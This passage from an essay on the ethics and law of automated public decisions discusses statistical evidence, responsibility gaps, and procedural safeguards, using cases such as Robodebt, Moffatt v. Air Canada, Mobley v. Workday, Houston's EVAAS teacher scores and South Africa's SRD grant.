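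Cohen's original numbers are a problem for this account. If John had bought a ticket and nobody else had acted differently, there would have been 500 tickets and a probability of exactly 0.5, which is not above the threshold. The finding against him would therefore be sensitive after all, though only by one ticket. A defender could say that we should instead imagine John changing places with someone who paid, but that needs a justification too. Michael Pardo raises a different objection, that safety should matter in law, roughly whether a finding could easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) reply that they doubt safety has the value he gives it.

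Enoch and colleagues raise the most serious objection themselves. They ask whether you would choose for your children a criminal justice system that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the more accurate system. So they don't think sensitivity alone justifies the law's suspicion of statistics, a position they repeat in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*. They justify it by incentives instead. If John will lose in court whether or not he buys a ticket, the prospect of court gives him no reason to buy one. This is a good reason for a general rule, but it doesn't fully explain John's complaint if he did pay, because he objects to what the court did to him and not only to its effect on future ticket sales.

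Charles Nesson holds that a verdict must be a statement about what happened, such as "John got in without paying," and not about the evidence, such as "John probably got in without paying, given the ticket sales." In *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, Shaviro questions whether this difference matters. A conviction based on an eyewitness can carry the same risk of error, but people notice the risk less because nobody can calculate it precisely. Shaviro thinks that being more open about the risk is a weak basis for a moral distinction, though he finds the intuition too persistent to dismiss without examining it further. Nesson's requirement is also too easy to meet, since the benefits agency could do so by leaving the 0.7 out of its letter and writing "You committed fraud."

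### Group patterns and evidence about the claim

For assessment tools, the incentive argument is the most useful of these. One tool might give the claimant 0.7 because of her age, her postcode and the hour at which she applied, and another might give her the same score because the landlord who supposedly signed her lease in January had died the previous year. An honest woman of the same age and postcode who applied at the same hour would also get 0.7 from the first tool. If the agency stopped payments on that basis, people like her would have no additional reason to be honest. An honest woman's lease would almost certainly not carry a dead man's signature, so the second tool would probably have given her a lower score. The second tool's evidence also gives the claimant something specific to dispute.

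Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, points out that the gatecrasher case lacks the allegation about a particular act that courts normally require. Courts don't start with a defendant and then try to find out whether he has done some unspecified wrong. "Your lease is forged" is an allegation about a particular act, but a high score for people in her postcode isn't, even if the software labels it "fraud".

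Group patterns and case-specific evidence are not completely separate, however. All evidence involves comparisons with other cases, not just the group data that Loomis objected to in his sentencing. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, discusses car insurers that fit black boxes to record how customers drive. Each recording is of an individual driver, but it helps the insurer only because it can be compared with those of other drivers. Similarly, the dead landlord's signature is evidence because leases like that are usually forged. It is better evidence for stopping the payment than a group pattern because an honest claimant would be so unlikely to produce it. A mismatch between the lease and the address register falls in between, since an honest woman who moved in March could easily produce one.

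The choice of comparison group can also change the probability. A second calibrated tool that also had her electricity bills might give her 0.2 where the agency's tool gives 0.7. Both can be correct, because seven in ten claims with bank and address records like hers are fraudulent, but only two in ten are fraudulent when the electricity bills are also like hers. The agency can't defend the 0.7 just by showing that its tool is calibrated, because both tools are. It also has to explain why it left out the bills, and cost or privacy might be a good reason.

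Agencies can still use statistics. Some US appellate courts have accepted a DNA match from a database search as sufficient for a conviction without other evidence. Such evidence is heavily statistical, but a match would be extremely unlikely if someone else had left the trace. Group patterns can also help an agency choose which claims to check, though it shouldn't stop anyone's rent money based only on their postcode. If an unnecessary phone call costs £20 and a missed fraud £900, phoning is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above about 0.02. The agency should still monitor whom it phones, because people in one postcode may reasonably resent being checked every month.

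### Predicting one thing and deciding another

Even strong case-specific evidence may not address what the caseworker has to decide. Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight consequential ones in detail, including COMPAS. A fraud score is usually about the past, so it only partly fits their definition, but two of their seven objections still apply.

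Developers have to predict something they can count, even when the decision depends on something else. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the question was whether a child was at risk of maltreatment, but the tool predicted foster placement or repeated referrals. Optum's ImpactPro predicted future healthcare costs as a proxy for healthcare needs. It underestimated how much black patients would benefit from extra care, because the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. The textbook chapter also raises the possibility that the health system mainly wanted to cut costs, in which case the developers predicted the right thing for a bad purpose.

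The benefits agency has a similar problem because it can't observe intent. A claimant who lied about moving and one who forgot to report it may leave identical records, yet only the liar committed fraud. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, explain that if two explanations fit the same observations, more observations of the same kind can't show which is true. The tool might be excellent at detecting overpayments and still be unable to tell dishonesty from forgetfulness. Mukundan and colleagues don't think this gap is inevitable. For example, software that detects a form of diabetic eye disease in photographs has a clearly defined target with visible signs, although using it to guide treatment needs further testing.

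The other objection is that a correct prediction may not show what to do. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't change that. A defendant may be likely to miss court, but a reminder might work better than detention. A decision can also affect the predicted outcome. For example, higher bail can make reoffending more likely. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* describes how seemingly accurate predictions of unemployment can be self-fulfilling. In the benefits case, a stopped payment could lead to an eviction, and the claimant's change of address could then seem to confirm fraud.

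Jon Kleinberg and colleagues defend prediction with the example of an umbrella. Carrying one has no effect on the weather, so you need only a forecast to decide whether to take it. They think many policy problems are like this, including the choice of patients for hip and knee replacements, which are futile if the patient dies soon afterwards. They estimate that replacing the riskiest 10% of patients with lower-risk ones would avert 10,512 futile operations and delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived. Wang and colleagues object that almost four survivors would have to wait for each futile operation averted, and that patients who would accept the risk get no say. A mortality model can't settle whether that trade is worthwhile, because the decision also requires a *W* and an *M*, as the fraud threshold does.

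In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is presumptively illegitimate and that developers should have to justify it. In the journal version (2024), they say instead that their objections cause it to fail on its own terms. The evidence varies across their eight examples. For a life insurance tool, support for all seven objections is only partial or circumstantial, which they attribute to developers' secrecy and a lack of research. Those are good reasons to demand evidence from developers, but they don't show that every such tool fails. Later work has moved towards evaluating the whole intervention. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) proposes designing and assessing these systems by their effects rather than as isolated prediction tasks.

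### The same gap in human judgement

Defenders of tools can reply that people face the same gap. A judge who sets bail can't observe future crimes, and a caseworker can't see whether a claimant meant to deceive anyone. Committees also write rules that don't match a policy's purpose. The textbook chapter cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on US housing assistance, where authorities gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rent burdens. Helping the rent-burdened households seems closer to the policy's basic purpose, and the authorities rarely explained their choice. If they had used machine learning, they would have had to say what they were trying to predict.

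The chapter's answer is that defenders wrongly compare tools with individual officials, when tools usually replace bureaucracies, which have procedures and require reasons precisely because individual officials are biased and hard to understand. Like Lazar's reply about officials' hidden motives, this is a good reason to demand explanations from tools, but it doesn't show that officials get any closer to the right question.

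People do have one advantage over an automated assessment, because they can change the question during a case. When the claimant says she forgot to report her move, a caseworker can stop asking whether the agency overpaid her and start asking whether she lied. He can also use reasons that aren't predictions. Wang and colleagues give the example of US health workers, who were among the first to get COVID-19 vaccines partly because they deserved it for the risks they had taken. A ranking by predicted risk of death would have left out that reason.

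But a tool's fixed target is easier to find and correct. Researchers could trace ImpactPro's bias to healthcare costs because its developers had specified costs as the target. Nobody could run the same check on 200 caseworkers who each have a private idea of what fraud is. They also have private views about *W* and *M*, so two of them could read the same file, agree that fraud is 70% likely, and still disagree about whether to stop the payment.

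## Who answers for a wrong recommendation

Suppose the caseworker stops the payment and the claimant turns out to be honest. She moved in March, and the address register took three months to record her new address. The tool misjudges most claims from people who have just moved, and it gave hers a score of 0.7. By the time the agency restores her benefit, she owes two months' rent. She wants to know who is responsible, and the answer depends on what she means by "responsible".

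Someone can cause an error without doing anything wrong. The clerk who was slow to update the register helped to cause this one, and so did the claimant, by moving. A person is to blame only if they were also at fault, which usually means they knew or should have known about the danger and could have done something about it. Legal liability often doesn't depend on fault. A delivery firm generally has to pay when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist, even if the firm trained him well. People can also owe an explanation when they are neither at fault nor liable, like a surgeon whose patient dies in an operation she performed properly.

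The vendor trained the tool on past cases that included few people who had recently moved. If the vendor knew about this weakness and didn't disclose it, the vendor is probably more to blame than anyone else. If it warned the agency that nobody had tested the tool on recent movers, much of the blame shifts to the agency, which bought the tool based on one overall accuracy figure. The caseworker who signed had 72 seconds to review the file.

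The official who set the threshold at 0.6 is easy to overlook. Even when the tool works as intended, about three in ten people with a score of 0.7 are honest. The vendor may have delivered what it promised, and the caseworker may have followed his instructions. The official knew, or could have worked out, that honest people would lose their rent money, though not which ones. He may have had good reasons for accepting that, but it was his choice and he should be able to explain it.

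### Whether anyone is left to blame

We normally hold a machine's operator responsible for what the machine does because the operator can predict and control it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that learn. The manufacturer can't foresee how such a machine will behave after it has learned from new data, and the operator can't correct behaviour he doesn't understand, so nobody has enough control to be blamed fairly. Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap and thought that society would have to give up such machines or accept it.

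Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the system could make bad choices, the commanding officer couldn't control its choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths.

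For a benefits tool the gap is smaller than these arguments suggest. The agency can't predict which honest claimants the tool will misjudge, but a proper test would show roughly how many and which groups they come from. If the agency uses the tool knowing those figures, it has accepted those errors, and if it never ran the test, we can blame it for that, as we would blame a landlord who never had the boiler checked. Matthias's argument is stronger for a tool that keeps learning after the agency has tested it, because the test results may no longer describe the tool in use.

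The combined blame may also be too small for the harm. The vendor might deserve a reprimand for using inadequate data, the buyer for not asking a question it should have, and the caseworker for rushing. Together, these faults could lead to a woman losing her home, though nobody did anything nearly bad enough to match that.

### Blaming the nearest person

When responsibility is this scattered, people tend to blame whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone, because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They made serious mistakes, but Elish thinks the focus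 on those mistakes drew attention away from the automation that had put them in that position.

*Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) applies the idea to people who review hiring software, who are close enough to the decision to be blamed for it but too constrained to prevent it. Montgomery adds that an institution can also claim the opposite, that the system acted alone, and can choose whichever account does it less harm.

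That warning about institutions is fair, but sometimes a person really did decide. A caseworker who has twenty minutes, the whole file and a manager who welcomes disagreement controls the outcome. If he approves the stop without opening the file, he deserves much of the blame.

### Assigning responsibility in advance

Institutions can decide in advance who will be responsible for a mistake. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that someone of high enough rank could agree beforehand to take responsibility for what a military robot does, even if that agreement were their only connection to the act. A legislature could similarly name a director who answers for the fraud tool, and require the agency to compensate anyone whose payment is wrongly stopped.

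Compensation would also change the agency's incentives. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.1 was best for the agency's own budget, but the best threshold rose to 0.9 once the agency counted £8,000 of harm to the claimant. If the agency had to pay her that £8,000, 0.9 would be best for its budget too. But this depends on people claiming compensation. If half of them never do, the best threshold for the agency's budget falls to about 0.82.

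A claimant who receives the £8,000 could still ask why the agency thought she was a fraud. The director can explain why the agency bought the tool and how it chose 0.6. But if nobody concluded that she forged her lease, he can't give anyone's reasons for thinking so. An insurer could take over the payments but couldn't supply those reasons either.

After an automated stop, there may be no official who can tell the minister what was in the file and why it seemed convincing. Defenders of assigned responsibility can point out that ministers have always answered for decisions they didn't make, but a minister can normally ask the official who did.

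### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on arithmetic that anyone could have checked, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. The Department of Human Services compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax office records. If the figures differed and the recipient didn't supply better information, the department could spread the yearly income evenly over the period and calculate a debt from the average.

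Suppose a student earns nothing while she is on benefits from July to December, then earns A$26,000 in a job from January to June. If her employer's records give the whole Australian tax year, July to June, as the period she worked, her pay averages A$1,000 over each of the year's 26 fortnights. She truthfully reported no income for the first 13 fortnights, but the average makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 in each. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid A$425 each fortnight, or A$5,525 in total. A 10% penalty raises the apparent debt to A$6,077.50, although she owes nothing.

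Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that income averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That assumption is often wrong for people without standard full-time jobs, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

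The method also lacked a legal basis. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, which a yearly average doesn't show. The department had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the figure was accurate. According to LSJ, the main legal objection was to using an average as the only evidence of fortnightly income. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this was inconsistent with the legislation.

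The scheme also shifted the burden of proof. Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file, talked to the recipient and used their legal powers to get information from employers, according to a passage from the inquiry's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Under Robodebt, the recipient received an income figure and had to disprove it or face a debt and possibly the penalty. The scheme covered income as far back as 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Recipients therefore had to ask employers for old pay records, though only the department could require employers to produce them.

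The department treated this calculation as if it were enough to create a debt. But a welfare debt exists only if the law creates it, and no law said that people owed money because their average income was high. Unlike an authorised official's mistaken suspension, the averaged debts never had any authority, and they didn't gain it because many people paid. The scheme continued even though tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out.

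In November 2019, the government stopped using averages as the sole basis for debts and conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for demanding about A$2,750 from Deanna Amato. By the time the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the government had acknowledged unlawfully claiming about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collecting about A$751 million of it. Under the settlement, it agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts, but didn't admit liability. The judge, Bernard Murphy, thought the evidence pointed to a blunder rather than deliberate wrongdoing.

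The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, gave a fuller explanation two years later. It had to piece together much of the story from emails and briefings because there was so little direct evidence. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description the prime minister quoted when he released the report (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

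Holmes placed most of the responsibility on ministers and senior officials. She found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejects this finding. She also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred some people for possible civil action or prosecution. A separate inquiry reported in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had broken the code of conduct 97 times between them.

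The victims received compensation first and learned only much later who had known what. The new evidence allowed them to reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Holmes looked higher up than the staff at the counters and on the phones, who were the obvious people to blame. That took a royal commission with a budget of about A$30 million, which no individual claimant could have arranged.

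### "The software did it"

Companies have also tried to deny responsibility for their software. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy, published on another page of its website, didn't allow applications after travel.

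In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, recorded the airline's argument that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline didn't explain the argument. Rivers said that it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and he called it "a remarkable submission". His description is often misreported as Air Canada's own claim. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one page against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

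Moffatt won because the airline had been careless about what it told customers and Moffatt had reasonably relied on what it said. Rivers didn't have to find that the chatbot could change the airline's policy. So a company can be liable for what its software tells people even if the software has no authority.

The decision helps the housing claimant only a little. The agency can't claim that the tool is a separate party, but it was the agency that relied on the 0.7, not the claimant. It isn't clear that a rule protecting people from misleading information also protects them from an accusation.

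### "The customer decided"

A vendor has a better excuse if its customers really made the decisions. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Mobley, who is black, over forty and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination. A company spokesperson told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that the tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process".

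In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of a discrimination case against a hiring-software vendor to proceed. US discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the work. Otherwise, employers could hand hiring to software and leave applicants with little recourse.

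She had asked Workday's lawyer what would happen if a vendor secretly designed its tool to screen out graduates of historically black colleges. The lawyer accepted that employers who didn't know couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, it seemed that nobody would be. This would also be a responsibility gap, but it would come from a narrow reading of the word "agent" rather than from unpredictable software.

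Lin's principle doesn't cover every program. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire. This distinction could matter to Mobley's rejection at 1:50 a.m. The time suggests that the rejection was automated, but it doesn't show whose criteria caused it. An employer's own rule, such as rejecting anyone without a particular licence, would work just as quickly at night as a learned model's assessment of his application.

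Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has harmful effects isn't the same as intending them. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group. Workday could be liable for that even if nobody there meant to discriminate.

On June 22, 2026, Lin let most of the applicants' additional claims under California law proceed. Workday had argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she answered that a business acting as an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. This is better than looking for the one party who "really" decided, since a vendor and an employer can each have done something wrong. But the ruling assumed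 the applicants' allegations were true, and they still have to prove them. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal another ruling, on age discrimination, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Even if the applicants win, they may not get a full explanation. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a May 2026 order in which another judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had curated the data, so attorney-client privilege protected it. A company could therefore have to compensate people who never find out what its tests showed.

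In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants to pursue the age claim against Workday together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In September 2026 the applicants asked her to certify wider classes, arguing that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive and complex (Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked her to break up the age group. It describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny (2026), in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*). Workday says that each employer switches on and configures the features for itself, and that there is no evidence the software ever scored most of the 15,000.

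Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. That is weak evidence by itself, because most job applications end that way and people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit. Comparing rejection rates by age at the two sets of employers would be more useful, but Workday says the data the applicants obtained don't include ages. Its point about configuration is stronger, because if one employer let the ranking decide and another ignored it, the software may have rejected people at the first and nobody at the second.

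Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Workday would in theory be as answerable to each of them as before, but few people would sue a software company on their own over one job application.

### Whether answering for a tool gives it authority

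The benefits agency wouldn't gain the power to stop payments by naming a director who accepts responsibility for the tool, explains it to anyone who asks and compensates claimants for every mistake. It would be treating claimants much better than the Australian government did, but the foreign firm with the leaked files could do the same and still have no right to stop anyone's housing benefit. Australian ministers were answerable to Parliament throughout Robodebt, and recipients could take the government to court, yet the averaged debts had no legal basis.

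Liability isn't necessary for authority either. In many countries, a judge who makes an honest mistake doesn't have to compensate the person who lost, but the ruling still binds until a higher court overturns it. Judges answer for their rulings mainly by giving reasons and being open to correction on appeal. A draw that settles a tied election has authority even though nobody can give reasons for its result. The returning officer only has to show that the draw was fair and that the law called for one.

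So having an accountable person is at most one condition of authority, and how much that person has to answer for depends on the decision. For a pension calculation, answering for the rules and for running the software properly is probably enough. Stopping a claimant's rent money on suspicion of fraud requires more. The agency needs a legal power to do it, and someone there has to be able to tell the claimant why they suspected her.

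## Which procedural safeguards matter, and why

An explanation of the agency's suspicion would help the claimant more before her payment stops than after. If she had seen the evidence in time, she could have explained that she moved in March and the address register was out of date, and she might have avoided any harm from the 0.7. Lawyers call protections like this procedural because they concern how an institution reaches a decision rather than what it decides. People usually defend these protections as a way to prevent mistakes. Some philosophers and lawyers also think an institution owes them to anyone whose life it is about to disrupt, even if the protections don't change the result.

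### What each safeguard does

Notice comes first, because the claimant can't use the other safeguards without it. A letter that says "your lease and the address register disagree, and we plan to stop your payment on the 14th" tells her what to look for and how long she has, while "your claim is under review" gives her little to go on.

Disclosing the evidence lets her compare it with what she knows. The agency has the register entry, but only she knows when she moved, so she is the person most likely to notice that the entry is three months old.

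A hearing lets a claimant add evidence the tool never had, such as a letter from her landlord. She can also argue about the rule, for instance by admitting that she reported her move late but pointing out that the regulations excuse a delay caused by illness. For most housing claims, a phone call would be enough, as long as the person on the other end can cancel the stop on payments.

When an agency gives a claimant its reasons for stopping her payment, she can judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble and what she would have to show. Giving reasons also commits the agency to applying them consistently. If it tells her that a mismatch with the register was enough to stop her payment, it will have trouble explaining why another claimant with the same mismatch kept his.

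In human reconsideration, someone at the agency looks at the case again. This is quick and cheap and can catch obvious mistakes, but the reviewer usually has the same file, score and manager as the first caseworker. An independent appeal goes to a body outside the agency, such as a tribunal, which can tell the agency that it has misread the law. But an appeal usually corrects one case at a time, which is how Robodebt continued despite so many defeats in tribunals.

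The later safeguards depend on the earlier ones. An independent judge can't do much for claimants who don't know what evidence they have to answer, which was the problem for teachers in Houston. The judge also can't do much for claimants whose own evidence the judge isn't allowed to look at, which was the problem for people who applied for a relief grant in South Africa.

### Scores that teachers couldn't check

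Houston's public school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS predicts pupils' test results from their earlier ones, then attributes the difference between the predicted and actual results to the teacher. The district treated low scores as a ground for dismissal, and a group of teachers and their union sued.

SAS kept its method secret, and the district didn't check the scores it bought. The district conceded that teachers couldn't recalculate their scores from the available information. Finding an error might not have helped either. The scores depended on one another, and the district had told teachers that correcting one would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everybody, which might change other teachers' scores.

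In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith let the teachers go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them due process, because they had a protected interest in their jobs and no meaningful way to check that their scores had been calculated correctly. He rejected their separate claim that the scores were too poor a measure to use at all, since the US Constitution allows governments to use imprecise measures. He didn't think SAS had to disclose its method. If keeping the method secret was incompatible with due process, the district could abandon the policy instead. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that they couldn't verify.

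A teacher can ask a head teacher which lesson went badly and dispute the answer, even though nobody can recalculate the head's opinion either. With an EVAAS score, a teacher could say little more than that it seemed wrong.

### An appeal that excluded new evidence

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with almost no income. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic, and from April 2022 people could apply only online. The social security agency then checked each applicant against bank records and government databases. The bank check treated every deposit as income, including money the applicant was holding for somebody else, and anyone who received more than R624 in a month was ineligible. The databases were often out of date. For example, the student aid register still listed former students.

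An applicant who disagreed had 90 days to appeal to an independent tribunal. But the regulations barred any evidence that the applicant hadn't already given the agency, and the online application had no place to upload extra documents. An applicant rejected because of an old record therefore couldn't show the tribunal that the record was old.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government, which had defended the bank checks as "procedural safeguards" for public money. Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, but held that they must also be reasonable and fair to applicants. He found that the automated bank check and the database checks were neither. He also held that "income" meant money people receive regularly from work or investments. The government had already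 conceded that the appeal was too narrow. According to Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), the judgment means that appeals must allow applicants to submit new evidence.

The number of people the checks wrongly excluded is uncertain. The organisations that brought the case cited a research unit's 2021 estimate that the system falsely rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. The estimate is rough because the unit inferred it from the age of the unemployment data and how often South Africans change jobs. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley blames the digital process for a fall in the number of beneficiaries from 16 million to 5.6 million. But the April 2022 regulations also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, so stricter eligibility probably explains part of the fall. A settlement later led to the current threshold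 of R624.

Twala gave the government permission to appeal, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the agency's lawyer said that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". He added that people wrongly excluded because of outdated records could appeal and have their information corrected. Jason Brickhill, for the other side, replied that in-person applications would be an extra option for the minority who couldn't apply online. He said the government should change the eligibility criteria openly if it wanted fewer beneficiaries.

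The state has a point about scale, since officials could hardly check 15 million people by hand every month. But letting a rejected applicant attach a letter to an appeal would take far less work, and without that right the appeal is a poor way to correct outdated records.

### Pricing a hearing

US courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government must provide. George Eldridge received disability benefits until the government concluded that he was no longer disabled. It had sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor, told him its provisional view and the reasons for it, and invited a written reply. He argued that it also had to hold a hearing before it stopped his benefits. The Supreme Court disagreed after weighing three things: the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure, together with the probable value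 of extra safeguards; and the public interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The benefits agency could apply the test to 1,000 claims that score 0.7, of which about 300 are honest. It could stop all the payments immediately, or first send each claimant the evidence and hold a short hearing by phone. Suppose the hearings would clear 200 of the honest claimants and, by mistake, 50 of the 700 fraudulent ones. If each wrongful stop does £8,000 of harm, as in the earlier example, the hearings would prevent £1.6 million of harm.

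On the other side, 1,000 hearings at £150 each cost £150,000. The 50 missed frauds cost £900 each, or £45,000. The agency must also keep paying the other 650 fraudulent claimants until their hearings, which costs £300 each, or £195,000. The total is £390,000, so the test clearly favours hearings. It would still favour them if a wrongful stop did only £2,000 of harm.

The Supreme Court had ruled in 1970, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, that welfare recipients should get a hearing before their payments stop, because they may have nothing else to live on. It treated Eldridge's case differently partly because disability benefits didn't depend on financial need. A housing benefit for people who can't otherwise pay the rent looks more like welfare. The distinction also did little to help Eldridge, who, according to Justice Brennan's dissent, had lost his home to foreclosure and whose family had to sleep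 in one bed after their furniture was repossessed.

The risk of error is the hardest of the three to measure. Hearings reversed 58.6% of the disability decisions that people appealed that far, but the overall reversal rate was only 3.3%. Eldridge could cite the first figure and the government the second, but the Court relied on neither, partly because claimants could bring new evidence at any stage, so a reversal didn't prove that the original decision had been wrong on the evidence then available. In South Africa, where the appeal excluded new evidence, a low reversal rate would have been even less informative, since the tribunal couldn't see the evidence that would have exposed mistakes.

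### What the sum leaves out

Now suppose the agency buys a better tool and proposes stops only for claims that score 0.98. Of 1,000 such claimants, about 20 are honest. If hearings again cleared two-thirds of them, they would prevent about 13 wrongful stops and roughly £104,000 of harm. The hearings alone would cost £150,000, so under the test the agency should now stop the payments first and deal with complaints later. An honest claimant in this group stands to lose as much as before and may have an equally good explanation, but she gets no hearing beforehand because there are fewer people like her. The Court accepted this kind of result when it held that procedures should suit most cases, not rare exceptions.

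If the agency owes her a hearing as a matter of respect, her chance of being heard shouldn't depend on how many other claimants are honest. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) discusses two legal philosophers who support this view. Lon Fuller thought adjudication differs from other ways of deciding because the affected person takes part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in her favour. If that participation loses its meaning, he thought, so does the adjudication. Jeremy Waldron sees such procedures as part of what it means to govern people by law. They treat people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

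On this view, even a claimant who did forge her lease should hear the accusation and have a chance to answer it. Under the *Mathews* test, this has no value if her answer wouldn't change the result. Soon after the ruling, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw similarly argued that the Court had left dignity out of its calculation.

Still, Fuller's argument supports a hearing only if the hearing could change the result, whether or not it does. If a caseworker listens to the claimant, considers what she says and stops the payment anyway, the claimant has taken part in the decision even though she lost. If software will stop the payment whatever she says, she hasn't taken part. The two justifications are therefore closer than they first appear, because a hearing that shows respect must also be able to correct a mistake.

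Defenders of *Mathews* could count being heard as part of the private interest. But they would then have to give it a weight, and if that weight were low enough, the honest claimant with a score of 0.98 would still lose her hearing. The opposite view also has limits, because a parking fine doesn't deserve a week in court and money spent on hearings can't go toward rent. The most sensible reading is that cost can determine the form of a hearing, which may often be a phone call instead of a tribunal, but can't by itself justify refusing to listen to someone whose income is at stake.

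### What current rules guarantee

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It applies only to solely automated decisions that rely on a contract or on the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency would normally rely on a statute, which must contain its own suitable safeguards. Boardman and Lölfing report in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the *SCHUFA* judgment included the same three rights among those safeguards.

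The UK safeguards that Samiul Huq describes, in Article 22C, are similar to the GDPR's and also apply only to decisions that are solely automated. Neither article requires an independent reviewer, and the GDPR requires only intervention by the organisation responsible for the decision. Neither article requires a payment to continue while a decision is being reviewed.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what people are entitled to know. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it supplied even suggested her credit was good.

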